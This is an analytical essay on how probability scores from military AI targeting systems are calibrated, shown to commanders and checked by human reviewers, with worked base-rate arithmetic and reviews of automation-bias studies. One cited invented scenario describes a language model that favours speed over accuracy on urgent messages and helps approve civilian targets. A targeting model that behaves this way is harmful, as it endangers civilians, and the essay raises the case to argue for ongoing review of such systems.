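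Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that qualified for the analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). Mathematicians could therefore use the ratings to decide which problems to start with, though the ratings were too high to use as probabilities.

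Confidence scores can fail even to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could judge an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, higher confidence did not indicate a better answer, and sometimes it indicated a worse one. Guessing facts about a person from their messages is closer to what an intelligence analyst might ask of a model than solving mathematical problems is.

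### Correcting for a different base rate

A score that is calibrated in testing can be wrong in use simply because military objectives are rarer in the field than in the test data. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of examples from each category, since the training data would otherwise contain few examples of the rare one. A score of 0.95 from such a classifier is a posterior based on a prior of 0.50.

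The likelihood ratio is still usable. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and because the training odds were even, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 19. If 2% of the candidates in the field are military objectives, the prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49:

19 × 1/49 = 19/49

This gives a probability of 19/68, or 0.28. A candidate in that population would need a score of 0.9989 to have a real probability of 0.95.

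The corrected probability depends heavily on the base rate, which may be a rough guess. If half the candidates in testing were military objectives, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.16 when 1% of the candidates in the field are military objectives, 0.28 when 2% are, and 0.50 when 5% are. The correction also assumes that the original score was calibrated. If candidates scored 0.95 in testing were military objectives only 85% of the time, the corrected probability at a 2% base rate is 0.10 instead of 0.28.

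*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* explains that the method also assumes each category looks the same in the new place as in the old one, and only the proportions differ. Under that assumption, engineers can estimate the new base rate without knowing anyone's status there. Suppose a system flags 80% of fighters and 5% of civilians in tests, and 6.5% of the people in a new district. If the share of fighters there is b, then 0.80b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.065, so b is 2%.

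But the district might contain no fighters. If its civilians travel at night or change phones more often than those in the test data, the system might wrongly flag 6.5% of them instead of 5%. The number of flags would be the same, so the engineers would still calculate that 2% of the residents were fighters.

### Why the highest scores are often too high

Suppose a system searches 10,000 people, and the evidence supports a 0.95 probability of being a fighter for 100 of them and 0.05 for the other 9,900. The system usually reports the right figure, but in 1% of cases a fault, such as a mistranslated message or a record attached to the wrong person, makes it report the other one. It therefore gives a score of 0.95 to 99 of the 100 strong candidates and to 99 of the 9,900 weak ones. The average probability that a person in this group of 198 is a fighter is only 0.50.

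Faults are equally common in both groups, but the weak group is so much larger that its few faults produce half of the top scores. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It probably explains part of the result in mathematics, since GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose its own problems and so tended to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem. In a test on 100 strong and 100 weak candidates, the same system would give 0.95 to 99 strong candidates and one weak one. Their average probability is 0.94, so the system would seem well calibrated. Even in the full search, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be only 0.009, because 2% of the people have the top score. To find the problem, testers would have to examine people with top scores from a search as large as the real one.

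### Why calibration is hard to check in war

All of these tests and corrections need cases whose true status is known, and there are few of these in war. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong in fewer than 1% of the cases it scores highest, testers need to check about 300 of those cases and find no errors. The cases must also resemble future ones, and the enemy may have changed its methods by the time an army has collected 300.

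Armies learn most about the people and places they attack. If a system scores someone 0.4 and nobody investigates, nobody finds out whether the score was right. Attacks also follow a human review, so their outcomes do not show how often the system would be wrong without one.

Even the recorded outcomes may be wrong. Suppose an army attacks the 200 people from the first example, all scored 0.9, of whom 140 are fighters and 60 are civilians. Officials recognise 20 of the dead as civilians but record the other 40 as fighters, because nothing in the file contradicts the system. The records now show 180 fighters out of 200, matching the score of 0.9. If developers train the next version on those records, it will learn to classify people like those 40 as fighters.

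Some labels are disputed even when the facts are clear. Suppose 180 of the 200 people belong to an armed group, but 20 of those members only raise money or recruit. The score of 0.9 is calibrated under a broad definition of membership, but under the ICRC's definition only 160 people may lawfully be attacked, so the score should be 0.8. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats ambiguous labels as a source of calibration error that researchers have neglected in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

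A score that is calibrated overall can still be wrong for particular groups. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the examples of farmers who carry guns to protect their livestock and road crews in some countries who dig at night because it is cooler, which can look like insurgents planting bombs. In Gaza, people change their phone numbers because they have lost their phones or service.

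Suppose a system gives 1,000 people a score of 0.8, and 800 of them turn out to be fighters. The 1,000 include 200 herders who carry rifles, of whom only 96 (48%) are fighters, compared with 88% of everyone else. Testers will notice this difference only if they check the herders separately, which takes many more cases of known status.

Calibration within each group would still not spread the mistakes evenly. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 residents, and the system might give a score of 0.8 to 300 people in the first and 30 in the second. If these scores are calibrated in both districts, 20% of the people who receive them are civilians. If everyone else is a civilian too, the system flags 60 of the 760 civilians in the first district and 6 of the 976 in the second, so a civilian in the first is about thirteen times as likely to be flagged.

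### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. It guarantees how often that set includes the true answer, even when the scores are badly calibrated.

*Careful Judge* (2026) describes a rule for when a person should take over. The system gives a single answer if its confidence is above a cutoff. Otherwise it lists every possible answer and passes the case to a person. To set the cutoff, testers give each case of known status a "nonconformity score". The score is zero if the system was right and equals the system's confidence if it was wrong, so confident mistakes score highest.

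Suppose testers have 99 such cases and want the set to include the truth 95% of the time. They sort the 99 nonconformity scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the cutoff. If the system made 14 mistakes, the first 85 scores are zeros, and the 95th is the tenth-lowest confidence among the mistakes, say 0.86. The score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The set omits the truth only if the new score falls in one of the five places above the cutoff, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

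The crucial assumption is that the new cases are of the same kind as the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to have arrived in any order. It fails if the front moves, the enemy changes tactics, or the test cases came from another city.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% guarantee is an average over all cases. Among 1,000 new candidates, about 50 sets can miss the truth. Suppose that for 100 of these candidates, the set contains only "military objective". All 50 misses could be among those 100 people. Half of the people whom the system confidently calls military objectives would then be civilians, and the guarantee would still hold.

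Testers can use civilian cases alone to set the cutoff, guaranteeing that the system confidently labels no more than 1% of civilians as military objectives. This limits only the false positive rate, so where fighters are rare, most of the people the system confidently labels as military objectives could still be civilians. A commander wants to know about one particular person, but without much stronger assumptions no method can give a useful guarantee for every combination of features, because most combinations hardly ever appear in the test data.

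### What testing could establish

Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree over whether this covers decision support software. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) notes this dispute and argues that testing before use could not reveal every failure anyway. In one of Kwik's invented examples, officers under pressure write urgent messages to a language model that helps analyse targets. The model has learned to favour speed over accuracy when messages are urgent, a problem that testers working calmly had never triggered. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian.

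Kwik therefore wants armies to keep reviewing a system after they start using it, share reports of failures between units, and change how they use the system in response. Kwik presents this as good practice rather than an existing legal duty, and accepts that some first accidents may be unavoidable.

Human Rights Watch welcomes responsible improvement but says that armies may not use attacks on real people as a substitute for learning beforehand how a system behaves. It argues that adoption is outpacing testing, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It asks states to agree on common practices for testing, legal review, auditing and review after attacks. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have met a longer list of conditions.

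Both approaches rely on accurate information about past attacks. If officials record dead civilians as fighters, an army that reviews its system every month will keep concluding that the system works. Kwik's invented army learned of its mistakes from an outside organisation. Investigators who do not depend on the army's files may be the only check on those files.

According to Just Security, 52 states endorsed a political declaration under which people who use military AI must be able to make "appropriate context-informed judgments". The commentary objects that governments often discuss bias in these systems but never their uncertainties and assumptions. Kwik notes that the United States and NATO require some degree of explainability, but explaining how a system reached a score of 0.9 does not show how often such scores are right.

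Civilian developers, who face fewer obstacles to publishing their results, seldom report calibration either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none that included calibration results, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did. Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration results in 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial images. Where the word "calibration" appeared in those papers, it referred to adjusting the sensors.

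Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting a measure of calibration with every published test result, which would take little extra work where the tests already record the model's confidence and whether it was right. Lehmann and colleagues would also require tests under several conditions, because the models that were best calibrated on clear images were often not the best on cloudy ones. For targeting, testers would also need separate results for the highest scores and for each group of civilians whose ordinary behaviour might look suspicious.

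## How should a probability be shown to the person who decides?

Even a well-tested score can mislead if the person reading it misunderstands it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles on the island. Privately, the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), but they wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

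### Words of probability

Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, found in 1951 that people understood the same expression of probability differently. His office had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and a State Department official asked what odds that meant. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent writes that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

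Kent proposed a scale on which "almost certain" means about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin. In one of his examples, aerial photographs show a new airfield where every aircraft is military and the support area looks like those of known bases. Kent thinks this evidence makes the case "90 percent of the way", so the analyst should write "almost certainly a military airfield" to mark the missing 10%. He also wanted readers to work out the chance that each judgement is wrong, which is about one in four for "probable".

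Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that words could convey only a general impression. Their best argument was that many readers think the same way and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. An early CIA survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

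Dhami and Mandel note in *Words or numbers?* (2021) that after the intelligence failure over Iraq, agencies adopted rules for expressing probability, and virtually all of them chose words. The table compares the British scale in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) with the American one in *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies.

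| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

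An American analyst would call a 42% probability "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". Voss warns that commanders may be surprised to learn that "likely" includes events with a 55% chance. Commanders also use their own terms, such as "reasonably certain", which has no assigned number on the American scale. In 2022 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations and intelligence staff used different standards for such terms.

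### How readers interpret the words

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) showed 924 members of the public eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities they thought the writers meant by terms such as "likely". The participants' ranges overlapped with the official ranges by an average of 32% when they saw only the words and 66% when the official numbers followed in brackets. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up helped little. In a pilot test, only four of 12 people noticed the pop-up.

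This measure was rather harsh on readers whose range was narrower than the official one. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, even though that range is entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data by measuring how much of each reader's range fell within the official one. Agreement rose to 51% with words alone, 60% with the table or pop-up, and 82% with brackets. The order of the formats hardly changed, so on either measure designers should put the number next to the word.

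Vague words can also make a system's errors sound more or less common than they are. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health research, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, with wide variation. If a supplier calls errors "rare" and means one in a thousand, many readers will overestimate how often they happen.

Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested military participants on a task close to targeting. They gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart linking 12 people to a central point, and asked how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. In one version, each link carried a phrase such as "highly likely". In the others, the links varied in darkness or thickness, without a key.

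Participants distinguished levels of probability better with words than with line thickness, while line darkness did not differ significantly from either. In all three versions, they disagreed widely about what the same link meant. They also gave somewhat different answers when the same link appeared twice. Software that draws a thicker line for a stronger suspicion may therefore convey little about how strong the suspicion is. A key might have helped, and the experiment did not test numbers.

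### Probability and confidence

American and British analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. The UK government says this rating describes how sound the basis for a probability is, which is close to what Keynes called weight. The farm and the warehouse from the earlier example could both be "likely" military objectives, with low confidence for the farm and high confidence for the warehouse.

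ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to prevent confusion. But its directive never defined the confidence levels, and a study from the National Intelligence University describes the guidance as a struggle to implement.

Readers confuse confidence with probability. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. A statement of low confidence affected where readers placed their estimate more than how wide a range of probabilities they considered plausible, although it should widen that range. This was true of both analysts and the public.

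A commander who made this mistake would think that the farm was less likely than the warehouse to be a military objective, although both have a probability of 0.7. Giving the number of earlier cases might avoid the problem. "Six of eight similar buildings" and "699 of 998 similar buildings" show the difference in the amount of evidence without a second scale.

### Do numbers claim too much precision?

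The British government prefers to express probabilities in words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might seem more precise than it is. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a leading intelligence textbook about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

Friedman and colleagues tested whether such distinctions contain information. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers about international events, such as elections and nuclear tests. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and measured how much the Brier score worsened. The table gives the average increase in error.

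| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Best forecasters (top 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands (the American scale) | 0.7% | 6% |
| Three bands (low, moderate, high) | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands (likely, unlikely) | 31% | 562% |

The seven-band scale made most forecasters' estimates only slightly less accurate. The figures in the last column look large partly because the best forecasters' errors were already so small. But the calculation assumes that readers take each word to mean the middle of its band, and Wintle's experiment shows that many do not.

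These forecasts were about events an average of 76 days ahead. Friedman and colleagues expect judgements about the present to be easier, but had no data to confirm it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive numerical estimates tend to be overconfident, so using numbers does not remove bias. One of Friedman's co-authors, Barbara Mellers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that broad categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

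A decision support system already produces a number, so the choice is whether to show it or replace it with a word. The screen doesn't need to show a figure as precise as 0.8372. About three-quarters of the forecasts in Friedman's data were multiples of five percentage points, and a display could round to the same steps without losing much.

Expressing a probability in words also makes it hard to take account of new evidence. Suppose the screen shows that a target is "very likely" military, meaning 80–95%, and an officer then learns something that is four times as probable if the target is civilian as if it is military. The updated probability that the target is military could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. If the screen had shown 80%, the officer could have worked out that the updated probability was 50%. According to research that Dhami and colleagues cite, analysts guess when they combine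 probabilities expressed in words.

### Natural frequencies

A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count of cases. Suppose 5% of the residents of a district are fighters, and a system flags 95% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians. Few people can work out from these percentages what share of those flagged are civilians.

A probability is easier to understand when it is shown as counts. Suppose that of 10,000 residents, 500 are fighters and 9,500 are civilians. The system flags 475 of the fighters and 950 of the civilians, so 950 of the 1,425 people flagged, or about 67 in every 100, are civilians.

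These counts help because they already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare 475 with 950. The phrase "95 of every 100 fighters and 10 of every 100 civilians" also uses counts but leaves out how many fighters there are, so it is no easier to understand than the percentages.

In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that students solved 46% of Bayesian inference problems when given natural frequencies and 16% when given probabilities. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower average success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. A 2018 study by Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss found one reason most people still fail with natural frequencies. Many participants converted them back into probabilities before calculating.

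Training may help. In 2015 David Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts a short lesson in organising the information in such problems, and their answers then agreed better with Bayes' rule. He tested them immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

Most of these experiments asked people to do the calculation. A display can do it for them and show only the result: "of 100 people flagged like this, 67 are civilians". This wording can mislead because it sounds like a count of real cases even if the figure comes from an assumed base rate. If 2% of the residents are fighters instead of 5%, the figure rises to 84, and if 10% are, it falls to 49. The display should therefore state whether the 67 was counted or calculated and, if calculated, from what base rate.

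### What a screen can show

The table shows five ways to present the farm, whose score of 0.70 came from only eight earlier cases.

| Display | Possible entry | What the reader cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.70 | How much evidence there is |
| Range | 0.45 to 0.90 | What would narrow it |
| Evidence for and against | Lorries arrive at night; no guards | How much each fact counts |
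| Past results | Of 8 similar buildings, 2 were civilian | Whether this building differs from those 8 |
| Category | Military objective | How close the decision was |

The argument for the simplest display is that people act on the overall meaning of a message. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, argues that decision makers often lack the specialist knowledge to interpret an analysis correctly, and that analysts should convey its bottom-line meaning in context. For the farm, that might be "probably a weapons store, but we have seen few buildings like it". The label "military objective" alone would leave out the doubt, which is part of the meaning.

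Lists of evidence let a reader spot a wrong address or an outdated photograph. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* asks analysts to include contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgement. But readers may count the items instead of weighing them. Suppose a screen lists six independent facts in favour of military status, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and one against, with a ratio of 0.1. The count is six to one for military status, but the product of the ratios is about 0.3, so the evidence as a whole favours civilian status.

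The figure closest to what a commander needs is the share of past flags that proved wrong in similar cases. If 10% of all flags were wrong, but 30% of those with scores near 0.7 were, the 10% figure would understate the risk that a target scored near 0.7 is not a military objective.

Language models can also show doubt in ordinary sentences. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's unclear, but" had a weaker effect.

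Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models were right when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence reduced this overestimation. The study did not use military participants or a military task, and an officer working through a queue of targets may read the explanations differently.

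### Cut-offs and rankings

Someone eventually has to apply a cut-off, but if the software applies it before displaying the result, the person deciding can't see how close the case was. With a cut-off of 0.80, candidates at 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite labels, although the number who would be civilians differs little, at 210 and 190 in every 1,000. Candidates at 0.81 and 0.99 get the same label, although only 10 in every 1,000 of those at 0.99 would be civilians.

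An observation with a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 is enough to cross the line, raising the probability from 0.79 to 0.81, though it would hardly matter anywhere else on the scale. The American scale of words has the same boundary, so this observation would also change "likely" to "very likely".

Repeated scoring makes the problem worse. Suppose a candidate's true probability is 0.79, but the score varies slightly with each new image and has a 30% chance of exceeding 0.80 each time. After five images, the score has an 83% chance of having exceeded 0.80 at least once. If the system keeps the label after the first crossing, most such candidates will be flagged even though the evidence against them has not grown. Showing the score's history next to the label would reveal this.

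A ranked list can hide the probabilities completely. Suppose the top 20 people in one district each have at least a 0.90 probability of being fighters, and the top 20 in another average 0.10. A list that shows only names and ranks looks the same for both districts, although on average 18 of the 20 people listed in the second would be civilians. If analysts work through 20 names a day, the person ranked 21st yesterday is first today, even if that person's probability of being a fighter hasn't changed. A ranking can help analysts decide whom to investigate first, but they also need the probabilities to decide when to stop.

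### Counting the same fact twice

*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* found that participants were more willing to trust such intelligence when non-AI sources corroborated it. This makes sense only if the system had not already used those sources.

Someone who reads a score can count evidence twice, just as an analyst who starts from a list of suspects can. Suppose a screen shows a score of 0.80 for a man and lists the main evidence behind it, including a phone call to a known commander with a likelihood ratio of 6. If an officer gives the call its full weight again, the officer's estimate rises to 0.96. If the required probability is 0.90, the officer will approve an attack that the evidence does not support.

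The display could prevent this by showing that the score includes the call and would be 0.40 without it. The officer could then see how much the score depends on the call and check who made it.

Removing one fact at a time does not always show which facts matter. In the earlier example of people who had moved home, five traits came from the same move. If the system handles them correctly, removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged because the other four still indicate the move. A reader would conclude that none of the five mattered. The display has to group facts that share a cause or a source and show how the score changes when it removes the whole group.

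Readers can also count the base rate twice or not at all. The earlier correction, for a district where 2% of the candidates were military objectives, reduced a score of 0.95 to 0.28. An officer who sees 0.28, remembers that military objectives are rare there and applies the same correction again will get less than 0.01. An officer who sees an uncorrected 0.95 and assumes that it already includes the correction makes the more dangerous mistake. The screen therefore needs to show the base rate built into the score.

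An article in The Cipher Brief suggests giving a language model the same reports as the analyst, asking it for its own probability, and comparing the two estimates. A disagreement could expose a flaw in the analyst's reasoning, but agreement is much weaker evidence about the target, because both estimates come from the same reports and would share any error in them.

The officer can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a fact, assuming the system has already used it. Suppose a building has a score of 0.80, and a patrol then reports children going in and out, which is ten times as probable at a civilian building as at a military one. The probability should fall to 0.29, but if the officer wrongly assumes the score already includes the report, it stays at 0.80. To prevent both mistakes, the display would have to list the information the system used, the date of each item, and the available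 sources it did not search.

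## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns against presuming that a person will correct a decision support system's errors before anyone attacks. How well human review works depends on how many of the system's mistakes reviewers find and how many correct proposals they reject.

### What an approval is worth

A reviewer's approval can be strong or weak evidence that a target is a military objective. Suppose a system flags 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are military objectives and 100 are civilian. The table shows what different reviewers would approve.

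| Civilians rejected | Military objectives rejected | Candidates approved | Civilians among them | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 895 | 40 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 945 | 90 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 905 | 95 | 10.5% |

The reviewer who catches 60% of the civilians approves 95% of military objectives and 40% of civilians, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and an approval adds almost no evidence to the machine's flag. The reviewer in the fourth row does no better than rejecting files at random, and the one in the last row makes the list slightly worse.

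Wolf calls the share of wrong flags that the reviewer catches the "detection rate". An army cannot infer it from how often reviewers agree with the machine. The reviewers in the second and third rows approve similar shares of the files, 89.5% and 94.5%, but one catches six times as many wrongly flagged civilians as the other. A high approval rate may also mean that the machine makes few mistakes. To measure detection, an army would have to slip cases whose status it already knows into the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

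Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the machine wrongly identifies 100 civilians as targets. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of them, 16 remain. If the second reviewer trusts the first one's approval, nearly all of the 40 that the first one missed will remain.

### Looking again at the same data

Wolf describes a "human plausibility test" in which the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and judges whether the proposal seems right. Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could retrace the whole classification, because there are too many features and too little time. How well the test works would probably depend on the reviewer's training, working hours and time for each review, and on how understandable the system is.

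Even a good reviewer has difficulty catching the machine's mistakes, because the civilians it flags are the ones whose data look suspicious. Suppose a reviewer examines the files of 10,000 civilians, clears 9,000 and fails to clear the other 1,000. The machine has flagged 100 of the same 10,000. If 90 of those 100 are among the civilians the reviewer failed to clear, the reviewer has caught only 10% of the machine's mistakes. Testing the reviewer on files chosen at random from the 10,000 would have suggested a rate of 90%.

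Human review works best on errors that are visible in the file, such as a record attached to the wrong person. Suppose that such errors put 30 of the 100 civilians on the list, and that the data on the other 70 are accurate but misleading. The reviewer catches 24 of the 30 errors. The other 70 files look just like those of real military objectives, so the reviewer rejects them at the same 5% rate, which removes three or four more civilians. About 72 civilians remain on the list, and 7.8% of the approvals are wrong.

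If the reviewer then obtains new information that identifies 60% of the remaining civilians, but again leads the reviewer to wrongly reject 5% of the military objectives, the share of wrong approvals falls to 3.4%. This is Wolf's other kind of check, in which the reviewer applies features that the system has not used. The new information can come from a sensor or from the reviewer's own knowledge. For example, an officer who knows that local road crews dig at night can interpret the same footage differently from a system that lacks this information.

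Checking an additional feature catches only the errors that feature can reveal. Wolf's example is the check, reported from Gaza, that a proposed target is male. If 10 of the 100 wrongly flagged civilians were women, a perfect check would leave 90 civilians among 990 approvals, or 9.1%. Reviewers can also misjudge the feature, especially if they are tired or inexperienced. Every added check takes time and leads reviewers to reject some valid targets.

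In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment with professional radiologists. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw patient information that the AI had not used. The patient information improved the radiologists' assessments, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they didn't allow for the overlap between the two, which were based on the same image.

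### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias can take two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a misidentified house. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, if a display normally warns about nearby hospitals but its database is out of date, an officer may take the lack of a warning to mean there is no hospital.

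The opposite problem, rejecting good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion, and it can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

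How much a reviewer should defer to a machine depends on the harm a mistake would cause as well as on which of them is more accurate. Suppose that half of the candidates are military objectives, that the machine classifies 90% of candidates of each kind correctly, and that a reviewer with separate information classifies 75% correctly. If the machine classifies a candidate as military and the reviewer classifies it as civilian, the machine's answer multiplies the odds that it is a military objective by 9 and the reviewer's divides them by 3. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

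Siding with the machine every time would give the most correct answers, but if an attack requires a 0.9 probability that the target is military, the reviewer's objection should prevent it. When both classify the target as military, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can therefore still be useful as a veto. Experiments that count every rejection of correct advice as a failure do not measure this benefit, because they treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

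### Experiments with identification aids

Much of the early research studied aids that help soldiers find or identify people. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

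In earlier experiments with nearly 275 students, published in 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people generally tended to rely on themselves. The students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but in practice they were more likely to disregard good advice from a machine. The researchers thought this was because people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a visible mistake damages their trust in a machine more than in a person.

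Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) studied a device that soldiers use to avoid shooting their own side. It sends a signal to a target and waits for a transponder to reply. If none does, the result is "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. They varied the device's reliability in a simulated combat task with 24 participants, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those participants made more appropriate adjustments to their readiness to shoot than the others did. In 2011 Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that how a display presents the reliability also matters.

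Other experiments on telling people how likely an alert is to be right have had mixed results. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands describes a later study of an automatic target-detection aid. Participants who learned of the aid's bias became more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. Finding more of the targets that are there is a real military benefit, but a soldier could do that while also shooting more civilians.

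### Cadets, civilians and AI advice

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

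People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them worse reviewers. But the experiment did not train anyone, so it can't show that training would change a person's reliance on AI in this way.

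Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original study who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers just over half as often. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still in testing. This made almost no difference to the matched members of the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. The public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of the easier trials. Since about half of the advice was right, they followed roughly 18% of the wrong advice.

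Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that military education may have helped. The cadets' greater skill is another possible explanation. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from an apparently well-tested source, and the switching rates are not adjusted for this difference in skill.

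The cadets would usually be right to consider testing, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" advice was no more likely to be correct. They responded to a claim about reliability, as Dzindolet's students did to an explanation. Outside a laboratory, that claim might come from a supplier that has never measured how its system performs in the conflict where an army is using it. Telling reviewers about a system's reliability can therefore improve or worsen their reliance on it, depending on whether the information is true.

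Participants in these experiments also gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer who reviews a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one, so automation bias could be more common there. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti, which found that the best remedies make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust.

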